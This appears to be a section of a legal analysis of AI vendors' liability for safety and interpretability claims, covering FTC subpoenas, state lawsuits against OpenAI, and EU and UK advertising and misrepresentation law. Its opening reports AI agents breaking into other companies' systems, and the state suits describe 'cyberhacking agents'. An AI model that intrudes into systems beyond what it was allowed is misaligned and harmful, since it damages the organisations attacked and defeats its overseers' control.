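On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran over 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and, according to an unnamed source, marketing materials. The FTC would need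 the marketing materials to compare the companies' public claims with their evidence.

The FTC widened its investigation on 26 October, when it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency said that people at other AI companies had also received demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs models. A demand for documents or testimony isn't an accusation, and the FTC hasn't alleged that either company made an unsupported claim.

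Eight states have accused OpenAI of deceiving the public. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts on 14 October, though news reports sometimes describe a single joint lawsuit. Florida had filed the first such suit in June. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. That allegation is quite close to a substantiation dispute, although the states also allege that OpenAI knew about the dangers and that people died. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

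*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. The state also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. Nobody currently knows how to show that. If a court granted the request, OpenAI would have a strong reason to offer interpretability results as evidence, and the judge would have to decide how much they prove.

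### What EU and UK law add for business buyers

The EU's best-known law on misleading marketing protects only consumers, but a 2006 directive covers advertising to businesses. Under this directive, national courts or authorities can require an advertiser to prove a factual claim where this seems appropriate, and can treat the claim as false if the advertiser doesn't provide enough evidence. This could matter a lot for interpretability claims, because a competitor or customer may have no way to inspect the vendor's model.

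The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Once those rules apply, the provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. A tool that only monitors a chatbot for lies probably wouldn't count as high-risk in itself. The Act also allows fines for giving authorities misleading information in reply to a request, up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, with a lower cap for small companies. An exaggerated interpretability claim could therefore cost a company more if it appears in a reply to regulators than if it appears only in marketing.

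In the UK, misleading advertising to businesses can be a criminal offence under 2008 regulations. The advertising industry's code, which covers most ads aimed at businesses, requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for a factual claim before they publish it. The body that applies the code can have an ad withdrawn but can't fine anyone.

A disappointed buyer would probably get more help from the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which applies in England and Wales. If a seller's false statement persuaded a company to sign a contract, the company can claim damages unless the seller proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement up to the time of signing. A seller that had never tested its detector would find it very hard to prove this. The buyer must still prove that the statement was false, and the contract may limit what the buyer can recover.

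### Has anyone sued over an interpretability claim?

In these cases, regulators challenged claims about how well products worked, what developers had trained them on, or whether the AI existed. None of the cases involved a claim to know what happens inside a model, and there appears to be no public enforcement action or lawsuit over such a claim.

It would be harder to prove that a tool had misreported a chatbot's reasons. The FTC could count Workado's mistakes because people know which texts an AI wrote, but here someone would have to know the chatbot's real reasons. An expert could change the prompt or the model's activations and see whether the answer changed as the tool implied, but the vendor could reply that the tool had identified one cause among several. The vendor could also call expert witnesses who honestly disagreed about what a feature or neuron represents. In a competitor's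 lawsuit, that disagreement might bring the vendor's claim under the *ONY* ruling.

Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. Interpretability claims are more complicated, and the FTC would have to ask what evidence experts consider reasonable in a field where many papers lack basic controls.

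Under the substantiation rule, the FTC wouldn't have to prove how the chatbot actually reached its answers, only that the vendor lacked a reasonable basis for claiming to know. If a company advertised that its tool "reveals why your model made each decision" but had never tested an explanation experimentally, its own files could be the main evidence. The FTC would have a strong case if it could show that customers took the claim literally.

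In lending, a wrong explanation can be illegal even if no one advertised it. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons they were rejected. A lender that copied those reasons from a SHAP chart could break the law if the chart was wrong. The lender would be responsible even if it had trusted the vendor's software, so it has a good reason to test the explanations before using them.

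For most other products, a regulator with limited staff will probably pursue the claim that is easiest to disprove. If an ad promises "98% accuracy" and "a window into your model's mind", the regulator would challenge the accuracy figure. Vendors may learn to drop the numbers, which buyers need most, and keep the vaguer claims. A buyer can counter this by writing a measurable promise into the contract. For example, a vendor could guarantee that when its tool identifies a sentence in the prompt as the reason for a decision, deleting that sentence changes the decision in at least 70% of an agreed set of cases. If the tool fell short, the buyer could claim a refund without asking a court to determine how the model reached its decisions.
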